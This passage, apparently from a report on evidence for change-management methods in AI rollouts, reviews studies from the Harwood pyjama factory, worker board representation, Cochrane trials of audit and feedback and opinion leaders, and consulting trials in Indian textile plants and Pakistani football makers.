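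A practice can be strongly linked to commitment and still have little effect on performance. Suppose fair treatment has a correlation of 0.5 with commitment, and commitment has a correlation of 0.3 with performance, on a scale where 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect one. If fairness affects performance only through commitment, its correlation with performance is 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.15. Fairness would account for only about 2% of the variation in performance between employees.

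Ten Have's team rated the claim that commitment is essential to successful change as inconclusive, so the outcome that researchers most often measure has an uncertain connection with success. People can also go along with a change they don't care about. In a 2002 study that Kamarova and colleagues discuss, uncommitted employees complied about as much as employees who were committed only because they would lose something by refusing. A department could therefore record full use of a new system while its staff do the minimum.

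In *Dynamics of Planned Organizational Change* (1993), Robertson, Roberts and Porras pooled 52 evaluations of the results of change programmes. The findings largely fitted their model, which links a programme to the work setting, individual behaviour and the organisation's outcomes. The evaluations may be biased, and they are more than thirty years old. More recent evidence about results comes from reviews of changes in hospitals, which record what happens to their patients.

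## Experiments on worker participation and resistance to change

The two reviews differ sharply over the claim that change succeeds when staff help to design it. Managers planning for AI need to know how far to trust it, because consulting staff takes time and is pointless unless managers are willing to change the plan. Much of the claim's reputation comes from one experiment, which Lester Coch and John French ran in 1947 with 46 workers at a pyjama factory in Virginia.

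### The Harwood experiment

The Harwood Manufacturing Corporation, headed by Lewin's friend Alfred Marrow, owned the factory. The workers earned piece rates (a set payment for each item), and some slowed down, complained or quit when managers changed their jobs. For *Overcoming Resistance to Change* (1948), Coch and French slightly changed the jobs of four groups and set new piece rates. The pressers, for instance, had to stack finished pyjamas in a box instead of on a sheet of cardboard.

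The pressers served as the control group. Managers told them that competition made the change necessary, and took questions. The other groups got fuller information and helped design the new job and set the rate.

| Group | Workers | Share in the decision | Output after the change | Quits in the first 40 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressers (control) | 18 | None | Fell and barely recovered | 3 |
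| Folders | 13 | Through representatives they chose | Recovered within about two weeks | 0 |
| Two smaller groups | 8 and 7 | Everyone took part | Recovered faster and ended about 14% above the old level | 0 |

The results match the amount of participation almost perfectly, but the numbers are small. If three of the 46 workers were going to quit whatever managers did, all three would by chance be in the control group about one time in 19. There was also only one control group, the pressers, so anything peculiar to them would look like an effect of leaving workers out. Desmond and Wilson (2018), in *Democracy and worker representation in the management of change*, note that Lewin had singled out the pressers as a close-knit group that held its output to 50 units and turned on a member who produced more. That member reached 92 when working alone.

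In 1981 Kenneth Bartlem and Edwin Locke published a critique showing that the groups differed in more than participation. The groups in which everyone took part were less than half the size of the control group. Managers had also made a much more vivid case for the change to the participating groups, showing them two similar garments, one of which had sold for twice as much the year before. Bartlem and Locke suggested that the workers' belief that the new pay rates were fair could explain the results. Locke had a rival theory to promote, since he was known for arguing that clear goals improve performance, but any reader can see the differences between the groups.

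The best evidence for participation came from a follow-up in which Coch and French reunited 13 pressers from the disbanded control group two and a half months later, for a job of similar difficulty. This time everyone took part in the decisions, and the group quickly reached the target. The same people had responded differently, so their earlier resistance wasn't just a matter of difficult workers. But the three who quit, probably among the unhappiest, were no longer there, and a meeting with the union had settled the group's worries about seniority.

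Coch and French's article hardly mentions the International Ladies' Garment Workers' Union. Workers had voted in 1946 for the union to negotiate their piece rates, and managers then changed those rates for the experiment. William Gomberg, a union official, said the union had not known about the experiment. Marrow agreed that the company had made no announcement, but thought it improbable that nobody had told the union. The two men also disagreed about the cause of a walkout at around this time. Desmond and Wilson argue that a union official could have checked the story about falling prices, since consumer prices had risen by 17% in the months before the experiment. A general index can't show what one garment sold for, but they are right that the workers had no independent way to find out.

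Marrow publicised Harwood's record widely. Burnes (2019), in *The Role of Alfred J Marrow and the Harwood Manufacturing Corporation*, repeats a claim from 1948 that the years of work with Lewin raised productivity by 20% and cut labour turnover by 65%. Among other changes in those years, Marrow hired skilled workers early on who had lost their jobs at another factory, and output rose after they arrived.

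### Later experiments

In 1944, French had tried to repeat an earlier Harwood experiment in which Alexander Bavelas let groups of workers choose their own output, but he got "very different" results. He blamed his own inexperience as a democratic leader. He may have been right, but the theory is difficult to test if every disappointing result can be blamed on the leader.

French, Joachim Israel and Dagfinn Ås reported the best-known repeat in 1960, from a Norwegian shoe factory. They gave five of nine four-worker groups a part in decisions about their work, but output was no higher in those groups than in the other four. Participation improved some attitudes, mainly among workers who thought it proper for them to have a say. The researchers suggested that the decisions had too little to do with output to affect it. Desmond and Wilson note that the later experiments received much less attention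 than the original, perhaps because they were less successful.

Nancy Morse and Everett Reimer ran a longer trial than either, spending a year and a half comparing sections where office clerks gained control over decisions with sections where control moved further up the hierarchy. Hardman (1971), in *Participation and Worker Satisfaction*, reports that satisfaction rose in the participative sections and fell in the others. Productivity rose in both, by 10% on average in the participative sections and by 14% in the others.

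Hardman also doubts that Harwood tested participation in any strong sense, because managers had decided on the change before the workers joined in. Workers had more power in a toy factory that George Strauss described. The women who painted the toys asked to control the speed of their production line, and got a dial. They varied the speed during the day but set it faster on average than managers had, and output rose to 30–50% above the expected level. The case had no comparison group, and the women were on piece rates, so they earned more by working faster, and had also got fans for their hot workroom. Still, they knew something about the job that its designers did not, which is the most practical argument for consulting staff about an AI tool.

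In some experiments, the gains may have come from setting a goal rather than from discussion. Bavelas found that a group that discussed its work and set its own targets produced more than one that only discussed it, and Lawrence and Smith found the same in 1955. Later researchers disagreed about whether people work harder for goals they have helped to set. In 1988 Gary Latham and Miriam Erez, who had got opposite results, designed new experiments together, with Locke as mediator. Goals that a supervisor assigned and explained worked about as well as goals set jointly, and goals assigned curtly did worse. If the same is true of workplace changes, a good explanation might achieve much of what participation does, at a lower cost.

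Studies of whole firms are more favourable to participation, though weaker in design. *Worker Participation and Productivity in Labor-Managed and Participatory Capitalist Firms* (Doucouliagos, 1995) pooled 43 studies and found that firms where workers took part in decisions tended to be more productive. The link was stronger in firms that workers owned and controlled. Successful firms may be more willing to share decisions, so causation could run the other way.

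The individual results are also a reason for caution. Among conventional firms, the three largest studies of participation in decisions, each with a sample of more than 800, found correlations with productivity of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.08. Of the six with samples below 100, five found correlations of 0.27 or more. Small studies often show large effects when those that found no effect go unpublished. Doucouliagos thought such publication bias unlikely, because economists disagreed so much about participation that journals would have welcomed negative results. But a referee pointed out at the time that negative results are not the same as results showing no effect.

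### Why the reviews disagree

These experiments help explain why one review rejects the claim and the other gives it conditional support. Participation affects attitudes fairly consistently but output inconsistently, and attitudes count for a lot in the evidence that Stouten and colleagues used. Ten Have's team was judging the stronger claim that participation is the key to success. Harwood alone could not support that claim, and the Norwegian and clerical results count against it.

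Both reviews do support a fair process, which includes a chance to speak. In a 1990 laboratory experiment, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley let some students comment on a work target before it was fixed, let others comment only afterwards, when they could not change it, and gave the rest no chance to comment. Students who commented beforehand judged the procedure fairest, but those who commented afterwards still judged it fairer than those with no chance to comment did.

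A manager could therefore win some goodwill with a consultation that changes nothing. Gomberg accused Harwood of something close to this when he called its methods manipulation. Such consultation probably stops working in a real workplace, where the same people are consulted again and remember what happened to their suggestions.

### Seats on boards and works councils

Participation can also be a legal right, and economists have better evidence on this form because changes in the law create natural experiments. Under codetermination, workers' representatives sit on a company's board. Critics predicted that these representatives would push up wages and owners would then invest less, because workers would take part of the return. The older studies that Doucouliagos pooled seemed to support the critics, since codetermination laws were associated with lower productivity.

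Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining studied the effects of putting workers on company boards in *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021). Germany had required stock corporations to give workers a third of the seats on their supervisory boards. In August 1994 it dropped the rule for new corporations with fewer than 500 employees but kept it for existing ones. They compared companies founded shortly before and after the change, using types of company the reform did not affect as a check. They found no effect on wages. Critics had predicted that worker directors would reduce investment, but investment was higher in the companies that had them.

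Finland gave workers similar representation in 1991, in firms with at least 150 employees. Jarkko Harju, Jäger and Schoefer found in *Voice at Work* (2021) that this did not reduce voluntary quits and improved job quality slightly at most. Firms became slightly more productive, used a little more capital per worker and were somewhat more likely to survive. A 2008 reform that introduced shop-floor representation had similarly limited effects. Interviews suggested that representatives mostly helped pass information between managers and staff.

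Both studies are much stronger than Harwood, but they address a different question, because worker directors with a third of the votes can't block a decision and rarely redesign anybody's job. The findings weaken both the claim that formal representation drives away investment and the claim that it keeps staff from leaving.

Studies of works councils are more directly relevant to AI rollouts. Employees at a German workplace can elect a council, and managers need its agreement before they install technology that can monitor staff. Using a 2016 survey of German workplaces, Sabrina Genz, Lutz Bellmann and Britta Matthes (2019) found that those with a council had less digital technology on average, but that councils seemed to encourage it where many employees did physically demanding work. Filippo Belloc, Gabriel Burdin and Fabio Landini found that, across Europe, workplaces with employee representation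 were more likely to use robots and other advanced technology.

The results may differ because the researchers studied different countries and tools. They may also reflect existing differences between workplaces with and without representatives. Staff who fear for their jobs have more reason to elect a council, and a company in trouble buys less new equipment whether or not it has a council. The effect of works councils on new technology is therefore contested.

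### Resistance as an explanation for failure

Managers often consult staff to overcome resistance, which many managers regard as the main reason change fails. Blount and Carroll (2017), in *Overcome Resistance to Change with Two Conversations*, state that most change efforts fail because of resistance, and give an estimate that 50% to 75% of change efforts fail. The estimate has the same problems as the 70% figure, and the claim that resistance is the cause needs separate evidence.

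Warrick (2025) traces the first formal use of "resistance to change" to a 1947 article by Lewin. Dent and Goldberg (1999), in *Challenging "Resistance to Change"*, argue that Lewin meant a force in the whole system, which acted on managers as much as on employees. Later writers dropped that context, and the phrase came to describe a psychological problem that employees had and managers had to cure. Burnes (2015) explains in *Understanding Resistance to Change* that even Coch and French, who put the word "resistance" in their title, held that it comes from the circumstances of a change and not from the individual.

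Accounts of the pressers' slow work differ. Coch and French recorded hostility, restricted output and complaints about a piece rate that they checked and found slightly generous. Gomberg saw a dispute about pay. He recalled that Coch showed him charts of psychological forces and offered two ways to end the restriction: raise the rate or have the union cooperate. If the rate was the problem, the workers were bargaining, and their slow work can be explained without a theory of resistance.

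In *Decoding Resistance to Change*, Ford and Ford (2009) warn that blaming resisters can make a change worse, because managers who feel threatened become defensive, damage useful relationships and never hear about the gaps and faulty assumptions in their plans. In a 2008 article with Angelo D'Amelio, the Fords had gone further and argued that managers help cause resistance, for instance by breaking earlier promises. This argument is based on reasoning and experience, not a measured effect. Some objections are mistaken or selfish, so managers still have to judge each one.

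Resistance could predict failure without causing it. Suppose a company introduces 100 AI tools, of which 50 are good and 50 are bad. Staff resist 10 of the good tools and 40 of the bad ones. 80% of the good tools and 20% of the bad ones succeed, whether or not staff resist them. The success rate will then be 32% for the tools staff resisted and 68% for the others. A manager might conclude that resistance had roughly halved the success rate, even though it had no effect and the staff were mostly right about which tools were bad.

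According to the HPO Center, Ten Have's team rated the claim that resistance harms change as inconclusive. Research on personality gives the claim limited support. In 2003 Shaul Oreg published a questionnaire that measures how much people dislike change in general, and found that professors with high scores were less likely to adopt a new online teaching tool. The result helps predict who will adopt a tool voluntarily, but it doesn't show that resisters make projects fail or that the tool improved teaching.

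### Consulting workers about AI

Most evidence on consulting workers about AI still comes from surveys and case studies. The OECD surveyed 5,334 workers and 2,053 firms in manufacturing and finance in seven countries, and reported in 2023 that workers whose employers consulted them about new technology were more likely to say that AI had improved their performance and working conditions. But good employers probably consult more and choose better tools, and the workers were rating their own performance. Virginia Doellgast and colleagues collected cases of negotiations over AI and algorithmic management for the International Labour Organization in 2025. Such cases are useful for learning what workers ask for and what agreements contain, but they provide no comparison with what output or quits would have been without the negotiations.

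The claim that consulting staff makes an AI rollout more productive is therefore untested, while the milder claim that people like having a say has decent support from other kinds of work. A company could learn more from its own rollout. For example, an insurer with 60 branches could randomly choose 20 where it only announces the tool, 20 where it also explains the reasons for it, and 20 where staff help decide which tasks it should do. Six months later, it could compare cases closed, errors and resignations. If the branches that got only an explanation did as well as those that helped decide, the insurer could do without many consultation meetings.

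## Randomised trials in hospitals and firms

Health researchers have run hundreds of trials like the one the insurer could run. They randomly assign hospitals, clinics or individual doctors to a method of changing how people work, such as a training day. They then measure how often staff follow a recommended practice, such as prescribing a particular drug for high blood pressure or ordering fewer needless tests. Cochrane, an international network that publishes systematic reviews of health research, has pooled the trials of several methods that change managers also use.

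Following a recommended practice is a form of use. The equivalent of performance is whether patients get better, which researchers measured in far fewer trials. But they relied on objective measures such as prescriptions rather than asking staff whether they felt committed, so their results are more reliable than most research on organisational change.

The trials also show how much can change without special effort. *Tailored interventions to address determinants of practice* (2015), a Cochrane review, lists a 1999 trial of steroids for women at risk of giving birth early. Use of the treatment rose by 108% in hospitals where the researchers actively promoted it and by 75% in hospitals that got only the usual publicity. Without the second group, the researchers could have credited the whole 108% rise to their promotion, although about two-thirds of it would probably have happened anyway.

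### What five methods achieve

In audit and feedback, somebody measures a professional's work against a standard and shows them the result. Educational meetings are courses, seminars and workshops, and printed materials include guidelines and journal articles. Local opinion leaders promote a practice to colleagues who already like and trust them. In a tailored plan, planners first find out what holds staff back, then use methods chosen to deal with it.

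The largest review, *Audit and feedback* (Ivers, Yogasingam and colleagues, 2025), covers 292 trials. The table compares its result with those of *Tailored interventions to address determinants of practice* and three Cochrane reviews: *Continuing education meetings and workshops* (2021), *Printed educational materials for healthcare professional practice and patient health* (2020) and *Are local opinion leaders effective in promoting best practice of healthcare professionals* (2019). A gain of four percentage points means that if staff in the comparison group follow the recommendation for 60 patients in every 100, staff in the other group follow it for 64.

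| Method | Randomised trials | Median gain (percentage points) | Middle half of results | Median in an earlier review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit and feedback | 292 | 2.7 | 0.0 to 8.6 | 4.3 |
| Educational meetings | 215 | 4.0 | 0.3 to 13.0 | 6.0 |
| Printed materials | 32 | 4 | 1 to 9 | 4.3 |
| Local opinion leaders | 24 | 10.8 | 3.5 to 14.6 | 12 |
| Tailored plans | 32 | No median; pooled estimate of about 10 from a starting point of 60 in 100 | Not reported | Not reported |

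Some trials did not report figures that the reviewers could use. The audit and feedback median, for example, comes from 177 of the 292 trials. *Knowledge translation of research findings* reports the older medians for meetings and printed materials. *Repeated analyses of national clinical audit reports demonstrate improvements in feedback methods* reports the one for audit and feedback, and *Gathering opinion leader data for a tailored implementation intervention in secondary healthcare* reports the one for opinion leaders.

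All four medians are lower than before. The fall is clearest for audit and feedback, for which *Growing Literature, Stagnant Science?* cites a median of 7 points from a 2003 review. Newer trials may be more careful, or clinicians may now follow more of the recommendations without help. Part of the fall could also come from how reviewers combined the results, since Ivers and colleagues went back to every trial and counted all the practices it targeted.

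Planners who quote these reviews can easily confuse averages with medians. For meetings, the median gain has dropped from 6.0 points to 4.0, while the average is 6.8. Comparing the old median with the new average would wrongly suggest an improvement. For audit and feedback, Ivers and colleagues also calculated an average gain of 6.2 points, giving more weight to larger trials. The averages are higher than the medians because a minority of programmes did very well. A manager planning one programme should expect a gain nearer the median, and a quarter of the audit and feedback results showed no gain or a loss.

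Patients benefited less than the changes in practice might suggest. Educational meetings produced a median gain of 0.1 points in patient outcomes. Printed materials probably made little or no difference to patients' health, and Cochrane could not tell whether opinion leaders helped patients. The UK Department for Business and Trade found the same gap between use and performance with Copilot, and the gap appears even where good evidence supports the recommended practice.

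### Why some feedback works better

Results varied widely between programmes. Ivers and colleagues compared trials whose feedback had a certain feature with trials whose feedback lacked it. Gains tended to be larger when feedback covered one person's work instead of a team's, compared that person with the best performers, involved a local champion whom the person knew, or came with a specific plan for improvement. Letting recipients help write the plan made no significant difference, which is consistent with the mixed results on participation.

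These comparisons are weaker evidence than the trials themselves because nobody assigned the features at random. A hospital that can supply a champion may also have better managers. Such comparisons can be unreliable. For example, the earlier Cochrane review linked repeated feedback to larger gains, while the 2025 review linked it to smaller ones.

Most programmes also combined several methods. More than half of the groups in the audit and feedback trials received some clinician education, and 15% received reminders. Programmes that added more methods had larger effects, so feedback alone may achieve less than the 2.7 points in the table.

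Tailored plans raise a similar problem. These plans, which resemble Michael Beer's advice to diagnose the problem with staff first, raised adherence from about 60 patients in 100 to 70 across the 15 trials that the reviewers could pool. But in all but one of the pooled trials that compared tailored plans with another method, the other method was sending out documents. The reviewers therefore could not say whether the diagnosis helped or whether any active programme would have done as well. Tailored plans also appeared to beat documents by more than they beat doing nothing, which makes little sense and probably reflects chance and the small number of trials.

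### AI champions and training days

Opinion leaders have the highest median in the table, but this result may not apply to the "AI champions" whom companies are often advised to appoint to encourage colleagues to use a tool, because a champion chosen by managers may not be an opinion leader. Most of the trials found their leaders by asking staff whom they turned to for advice. Grimshaw, Eccles and colleagues (2006), in *Is the involvement of opinion leaders in the implementation of research findings*, set out to compare this approach with one in which people identify themselves as leaders. A company that asks for volunteers is closer to the second approach, and will probably get people who like the tool, whether or not anyone listens to them.

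The results for opinion leaders also varied widely, from a 15-point fall in adherence to a 72-point rise in the earlier review. The most useful trials for a company compared a programme that included opinion leaders with the same programme without them. In those trials, the median gain was 7.1 points, and the middle half of results ranged from a 1.4-point loss to a 19-point gain. Cochrane suggested that leaders may occasionally have promoted some practices at the expense of others.

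Most of the trials barely described what the successful leaders did, so copying them is difficult. *'It depends'*, an overview of 86 systematic reviews, calls the usefulness of the opinion leader review questionable for this reason. No trial reported costs. Appointing champions may be worth trying, but companies have no tested description of what champions should do.

If a firm gives 200 people a training day and gets the median gain of 4 percentage points, about eight more of them will work in the recommended way. A programme at the bottom of the middle half of results would change how one person works at most, and one at the top would change about 26. The Australian Copilot trial reported much more impressive differences in confidence, but confidence is a different outcome.

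Cochrane found too little evidence to tell whether hands-on workshops beat lectures, as consultants often say, because only a handful of small trials compared them directly. Meetings seemed to work better when they were short and well attended and when the behaviour they were meant to change was simple. Getting staff to paste meeting notes into a summarising tool is simple, but getting them to notice omissions in the summary is harder and matters more. Trials with a high risk of bias also found larger effects, which is a reason to distrust the most impressive results.

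Printed materials have the same median effect as meetings, but the two medians come from different trials of different practices, so they don't prove that a leaflet works as well as a workshop. In the few trials that compared meetings directly with other methods, meetings did better, though Cochrane has low confidence in that result. But a leaflet costs very little, and a company could send a one-page guide to half its offices before paying for workshops in all of them.

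Feedback worked better where people started further from the target, so it might help the many office workers who are new to AI more than it helped doctors. However, health researchers promoted practices that experts had already agreed were right. Experts have not reached that agreement on many uses of AI, so an effective champion could also spread bad habits.

### Attempts to change a culture

Many AI plans promise culture change, as health managers have for years. Cochrane's *Strategies to change organisational culture to improve healthcare performance* screened 4,239 records and found no study that met its standards. Its page gives a 2022 publication date, but the search ended in October 2009, so the review doesn't cover later research.

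*The effectiveness of strategies to change organisational culture to improve healthcare performance* (Parmelli, Flodgren and colleagues, 2011) is a journal article reporting the same search, and it includes two studies. Both had good results, but each compared one site with one other, so other differences between the sites could explain the results.

Larson and colleagues tried to change the handwashing culture of an American hospital. Top managers backed the programme, and staff got education, fact sheets, product samples and supervision. The researchers put counters inside soap dispensers in that hospital and in a comparison hospital. Over the study, the count per patient-care day rose from 43 to 117 in the first hospital and from 30 to 56 in the other. One drug-resistant infection fell by 85% in the first hospital and 44% in the other, but there was no significant difference in a second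 infection, MRSA. The programme mostly used the ordinary methods already described, so calling it a culture change adds little to the explanation.

The other study took place in two long-term care units in Canada. Staff in one unit attended a one-day workshop on "spirit at work" and eight weekly one-hour sessions. Absence had been almost equal in the two units before, but afterwards it was 1.7% in that unit and 3.5% in the other. The result is worth testing in a larger trial, since a single popular supervisor could produce the same difference.

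Later work has not filled the gap. *Longitudinal evaluation of a programme for safety culture change* reports that a programme in a mental health service had no measurable effect on culture, attitudes or knowledge. The evaluators could not tell whether the programme had failed or their measurements had missed its effects. *Building a culture of safety in Australian residential aged care facilities* describes a planned culture programme and cites the research team's earlier review, which found only five studies of attempts to improve culture in such homes. The claim that a company can improve its performance by changing its culture is therefore untested, at least in health care, where researchers have studied it most.

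### Consultants in Indian textile plants

Far fewer trials have been run in firms than in hospitals, but some of the trials in firms measured output. Bloom, Eifert and colleagues published the best known, an experiment with 17 textile firms near Mumbai, in *Does Management Matter?* (2013). The firms were family-owned and wove cotton cloth in 28 plants. They had about 270 employees on average, which put them among the largest 1% of Indian manufacturers.

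J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India* reports that factory floors were often dirty, yarn was stored without a proper system, and on average 19% of the workforce did nothing but check and mend faulty cloth. Most plants wrote down their defects, but none had a standard way of analysing the records and acting on them.

The researchers hired an international consulting firm and randomly assigned 11 of the 17 textile firms to receive its full help. Consultants first spent a month in the chosen plants of all 17 firms, recording how each plant worked and recommending changes from a list of 38 standard practices. They then spent four more months at the 11 firms, about 15 days a month per plant, helping managers make the changes. The trial therefore compared advice plus practical help with advice alone.

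Plants that got practical help increased their adoption of the practices by 38 percentage points, compared with 12 points for plants that got only advice. Their output rose by 9.4% relative to the advice-only group, and total factor productivity, which measures output against all inputs, rose by 16.6%. The researchers estimated that this added about $325,000 a year to each plant's profit. They based the estimate on the improvements in quality, stock and output, not on the firms' accounts.

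According to the Innovation Growth Lab, the consulting cost $75,000 per treated plant at a reduced research rate, and the consultants said firms would normally have paid about $250,000. If the profit estimate is about right, a plant would have recovered even the higher price in about nine months.

In the trial, the people who resisted at first were often the directors, who doubted that the changes would be profitable. Consultants usually began with the easiest improvements in one part of a factory and moved on to harder ones after the first results had won the directors' confidence. This resembles Kotter's advice to produce short-term wins, but the trial doesn't test that advice because no group of plants started with the hard changes.

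The researchers tentatively suggest that the firms had not already adopted these profitable practices mostly because they lacked information. Directors had never heard of some practices and did not believe that others would raise profits, and urgency would not have helped a director who did not know what to do.

### What remained after eight years

In 2017 the researchers returned to all 17 firms to see whether the consultants' work had lasted. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018) reports the results, and the table shows the share of the 38 practices in use.

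| | 2008 | 2011 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants that got practical help | 25% | 60% | 46% |
| Plants that got advice only | 28% | 40% | 32% |

By 2017, the plants with practical help had lost 40% of their gain and the advice-only plants had lost two-thirds. Bloom and colleagues put the effect of the practical help at about 20 points in both 2011 and 2017, after adjusting for where each plant had started. In a simpler comparison of the changes since 2008, the gap narrowed from 23 points to 17. With so few plants, chance could explain the narrowing, but "lasting" may slightly overstate how well the effect held up.

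Plants that had received practical help dropped practices mainly because their managers changed, which accounted for well over half of the losses. Another reason was that directors had less time for the plant. Firms were most likely to abandon practices that few of them had used before the trial, such as displaying written procedures, and those that needed daily attention, such as meetings about defects. But of the 38 practices, 14 survived in every plant that had adopted them. These included preventive maintenance and a system for clearing old stock.

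This pattern fits the finding, described earlier, that committed employees will keep up a practice once it is routine. It also suggests a risk for AI planners, which is that if one enthusiastic manager runs the weekly check of a chatbot's errors, the check may stop when that manager leaves. Somebody else should therefore know how to do it and why.

Directors also copied the practices to other plants they owned without further consulting, and by 2017 those plants used about as many of the practices as the plants the consultants had helped. There was little sign that control firms copied treated firms. For a company with several sites, this is a reason to help one site properly before paying for consultants everywhere.

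By 2017, treated firms ran more looms per employee than control firms, and Bloom and colleagues inferred from this that labour productivity was about 35% higher. This figure is less reliable than the earlier one because they had no budget to collect output data again. The point estimates also suggest that employment fell by nearly a quarter relative to the control firms. The fall was not statistically significant, but it is plausible, since better cloth needs fewer menders and looms that seldom break need less watching. It is therefore reasonable for workers to ask how an efficiency programme will affect their jobs.

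Because the sample had only 17 firms, Bloom and colleagues also used a test designed for small samples. There are 12,376 ways to choose 11 firms out of 17, and such a test measures how often a different choice would have produced a gap as large as the real one. The effect on management practices passed this test. A few unusual firms could still have made the estimated effects too large or too small.

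### Consulting in groups

Few small firms can pay $75,000 a plant for consultants. In *Improving Management with Individual and Group-Based Consulting*, Iacovone, Maloney and McKenzie (2020) tested a cheaper approach with auto parts makers in Colombia. Some firms got their own consultant, while others shared one in small groups, an idea the researchers took from government advisory services for farmers. The group version cost $10,500 per firm and the individual version $28,950, according to the Innovation Growth Lab.

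According to the abstract in the AEA RCT Registry, individual and group consulting both raised the use of good management practices by 8 to 10 percentage points. Firms in the groups also had significantly higher sales, profits and labour productivity, while individual consulting had smaller and less consistent effects on these outcomes. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Group Consulting Produces Lasting Economic Gains for Auto Parts Firms in Colombia* reports that the gains from group consulting lasted ten years.

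The result does not prove that groups are better, since similar true effects can produce a clear result in one set of firms and an unclear one in another. But the extra $18,450 per firm bought no visible advantage. A trial with American doctors, included in the tailored plans review, had a similar result. Simon and colleagues found in 2005 that group and individual visits both increased the use of recommended blood pressure drugs by about 13 points, with no clear difference between them.

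Managers in a group can hear how a competitor solved the same problem, which may make up for having less of the consultant's time, though this is a guess. A company could test the group format cheaply in its own AI training by assigning some teams to one-to-one coaching and others to shared sessions.

### The football makers' new die

Unlike the Indian directors, who held back because they doubted the benefits, workers in Pakistan held back from using a tool that did work. Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017), in *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, studied football makers in Sialkot. Pentagonal panels do not fit together neatly on a sheet of artificial leather, so cutting them wastes material. The researchers invented a die, a shaped metal cutter, that wasted less, and gave it to randomly chosen firms. Nearly all of the firms stood to benefit, but after 15 months hardly any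 were using it.

The researchers suspected the pay system. Most firms paid their cutters and printers by the piece, and the new die slowed these workers down, at least at first. Suppose a cutter earns 10,000 rupees a month and works 10% slower while learning. He loses 1,000 rupees a month, and the owner keeps all the savings on material. Workers in this position resisted the die, partly by telling the owners that it was not worth using.

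In a second experiment, the researchers randomly chose some of these firms and offered one cutter and one printer in each firm a payment of about a month's earnings if they showed the owner that they could use the die. The payment was small for a firm, but it significantly increased the number of firms that adopted the die.

The football makers feared a loss of pay, which they had predicted correctly. Messages about competitors, or waiting for the frustration stage of the change curve to pass, would still have left the cutter 1,000 rupees short. The common change-management rule that people resist because they fear change is therefore misleading. It treats fear as a feeling for managers to calm, when the sensible response may be to change who bears the cost.

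The experiment also complicates the advice to listen to staff, who often know better than managers whether a tool is any good. These workers probably knew the die well enough, but they misled the owners about it. A manager who hears that an AI tool is useless should take the complaint seriously, but should also test the tool independently and ask how it affects the complainer's pay. A lawyer who bills by the hour, for example, has a reason to find fault with software that halves the time it takes to draft a contract.

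The payment gave workers a reason to learn, but the demonstration also let the owner see the die working, and the experiment can't fully separate the two effects. Some firms still did not adopt the die, so lost pay was probably not the only obstacle. The experiment is good evidence that lost pay can keep a firm from adopting a useful tool, but weaker evidence about how often this happens.

The Sialkot trial also adds to the evidence on the claim that financial incentives encourage change, which Steven ten Have's team found unsubstantiated. A general bonus for embracing change doesn't obviously address anyone's reasons for refusing, whereas the Sialkot payment compensated particular workers for a particular loss and depended on their showing a skill. Something similar may have happened at the Harwood pyjama factory, where the participating groups helped to set their own piece rates and so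 had some control over what the change would cost them.

### How far the results travel

The results from the Indian textile plants may not apply to an insurer or a ministry planning for AI. The plants started with only a quarter of the standard practices in place, and a firm that already tracks its errors and maintains its equipment has less to gain from the same help. Bloom and colleagues cite some evidence from a richer setting, a study by Giorcelli of Italian firms whose managers went on training trips to the United States in the 1950s. Over the next fifteen years, these firms did better than others that had applied for the trips but not gone.

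Firm size also matters. The Indian firms had several plants, four levels of management and directors who could order a change. Bloom and colleagues note that when other researchers gave smaller firms lighter consulting help, those firms gradually dropped the new practices over three years. Results from the Colombian groups are more encouraging on this point. Governments that want to help small businesses adopt AI therefore have conflicting precedents, and the results of their own adoption schemes are better evidence.

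The biggest difference may be that a cutting die stays the same after the worker has learned to use it, so a single payment can cover the worker's cost of learning. An AI supplier may change its product several times a year. If each version slows staff down for a week, a company might have to pay for that week each time or, while staff learn, stop measuring them by the number of cases they close.

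AI output is also harder to judge than cloth or footballs. A weaving plant can count its defects every day, and a football maker can see how much leather it wastes. A mistake in a customer letter drafted by an AI tool may not be discovered for months, if ever, so managers may struggle to tell whether a new way of working is an improvement. Only trials with AI tools can show how much that matters.

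## Experiments on how firms and workers take up AI

Most trials of AI tools compare people who have the tool with people who don't, so they can't show a company how to introduce one. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, for example, professionals at Procter & Gamble who worked alone with AI matched the quality of two-person teams without it. That result suggests the tool is worth having, but it doesn't help a manager decide whether to train staff, appoint champions or just hand out licences. To test change management, researchers have to give everyone the same tool and vary how they introduce it.

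In *GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks*, Büchsenschuss, Koch-Bayram and colleagues (2026) studied 316 employees in 42 teams at a European technology services firm. Some got an AI assistant customised with the firm's own knowledge, and the rest worked as usual without it. After three months, employees with the assistant were sharing knowledge more often and with more colleagues, and the number of projects they carried out rose most among generalists. Because the trial compared having the assistant with not having it, it doesn't test ways of introducing one. It also doesn't show whether customisation helped, because nobody got a standard chatbot, which might have done just as well.

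### Showing founders how others reorganised

A company can give everyone a good AI tool and see little change in its results, because the tool speeds up a step that wasn't holding the work back. Say a housing association takes 20 days to answer a complaint, and staff spend one of those days writing the reply. If AI halves the writing time, tenants still wait 19½ days. To cut the wait further, the association has to find out which steps cause the delay and whether AI could shorten, merge or remove them. *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) calls this the mapping problem and defines it as "discovering where and how AI creates value within a firm's production process".

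Buteau's *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work* reports a trial of whether examples from other companies help firms map AI to their work. The trial took place in an online accelerator, a programme that offers young companies classes, mentors and introductions to investors, which the business school INSEAD ran from September 2025. All 515 startups received about $25,000 worth of AI credits and software, plus a weekly three-hour technical class. The groups differed in a weekly one-hour workshop, where founders of 255 randomly chosen startups studied how other companies had reorganised their work around AI, and founders of the other 260 studied general business topics, such as how to describe their ideal customer.

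Nielsen's *Redesigning Workflows for AI* describes four of the companies that the first group studied. One was FazeShift, whose software collects payments for other businesses. Clerks used to copy figures between a spreadsheet, an accounting program and a bank's website. FazeShift automated the whole sequence and left people only the cases that the software flagged. Another was Ranger, whose founder first tested customers' software by hand, learned which steps were routine, and then automated those. That let Ranger earn money early and put off raising outside capital.

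The workshops had large effects:

| Outcome | Startups that studied AI reorganisation, compared with the rest | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of AI | 8.8 against 6.1 (44% more) | Founders' weekly reports, which people then checked |
| Tasks completed | 12% more | Founders' weekly reports, which people then checked |
| Paying customers | 18% more likely to have any | Founders' weekly reports |
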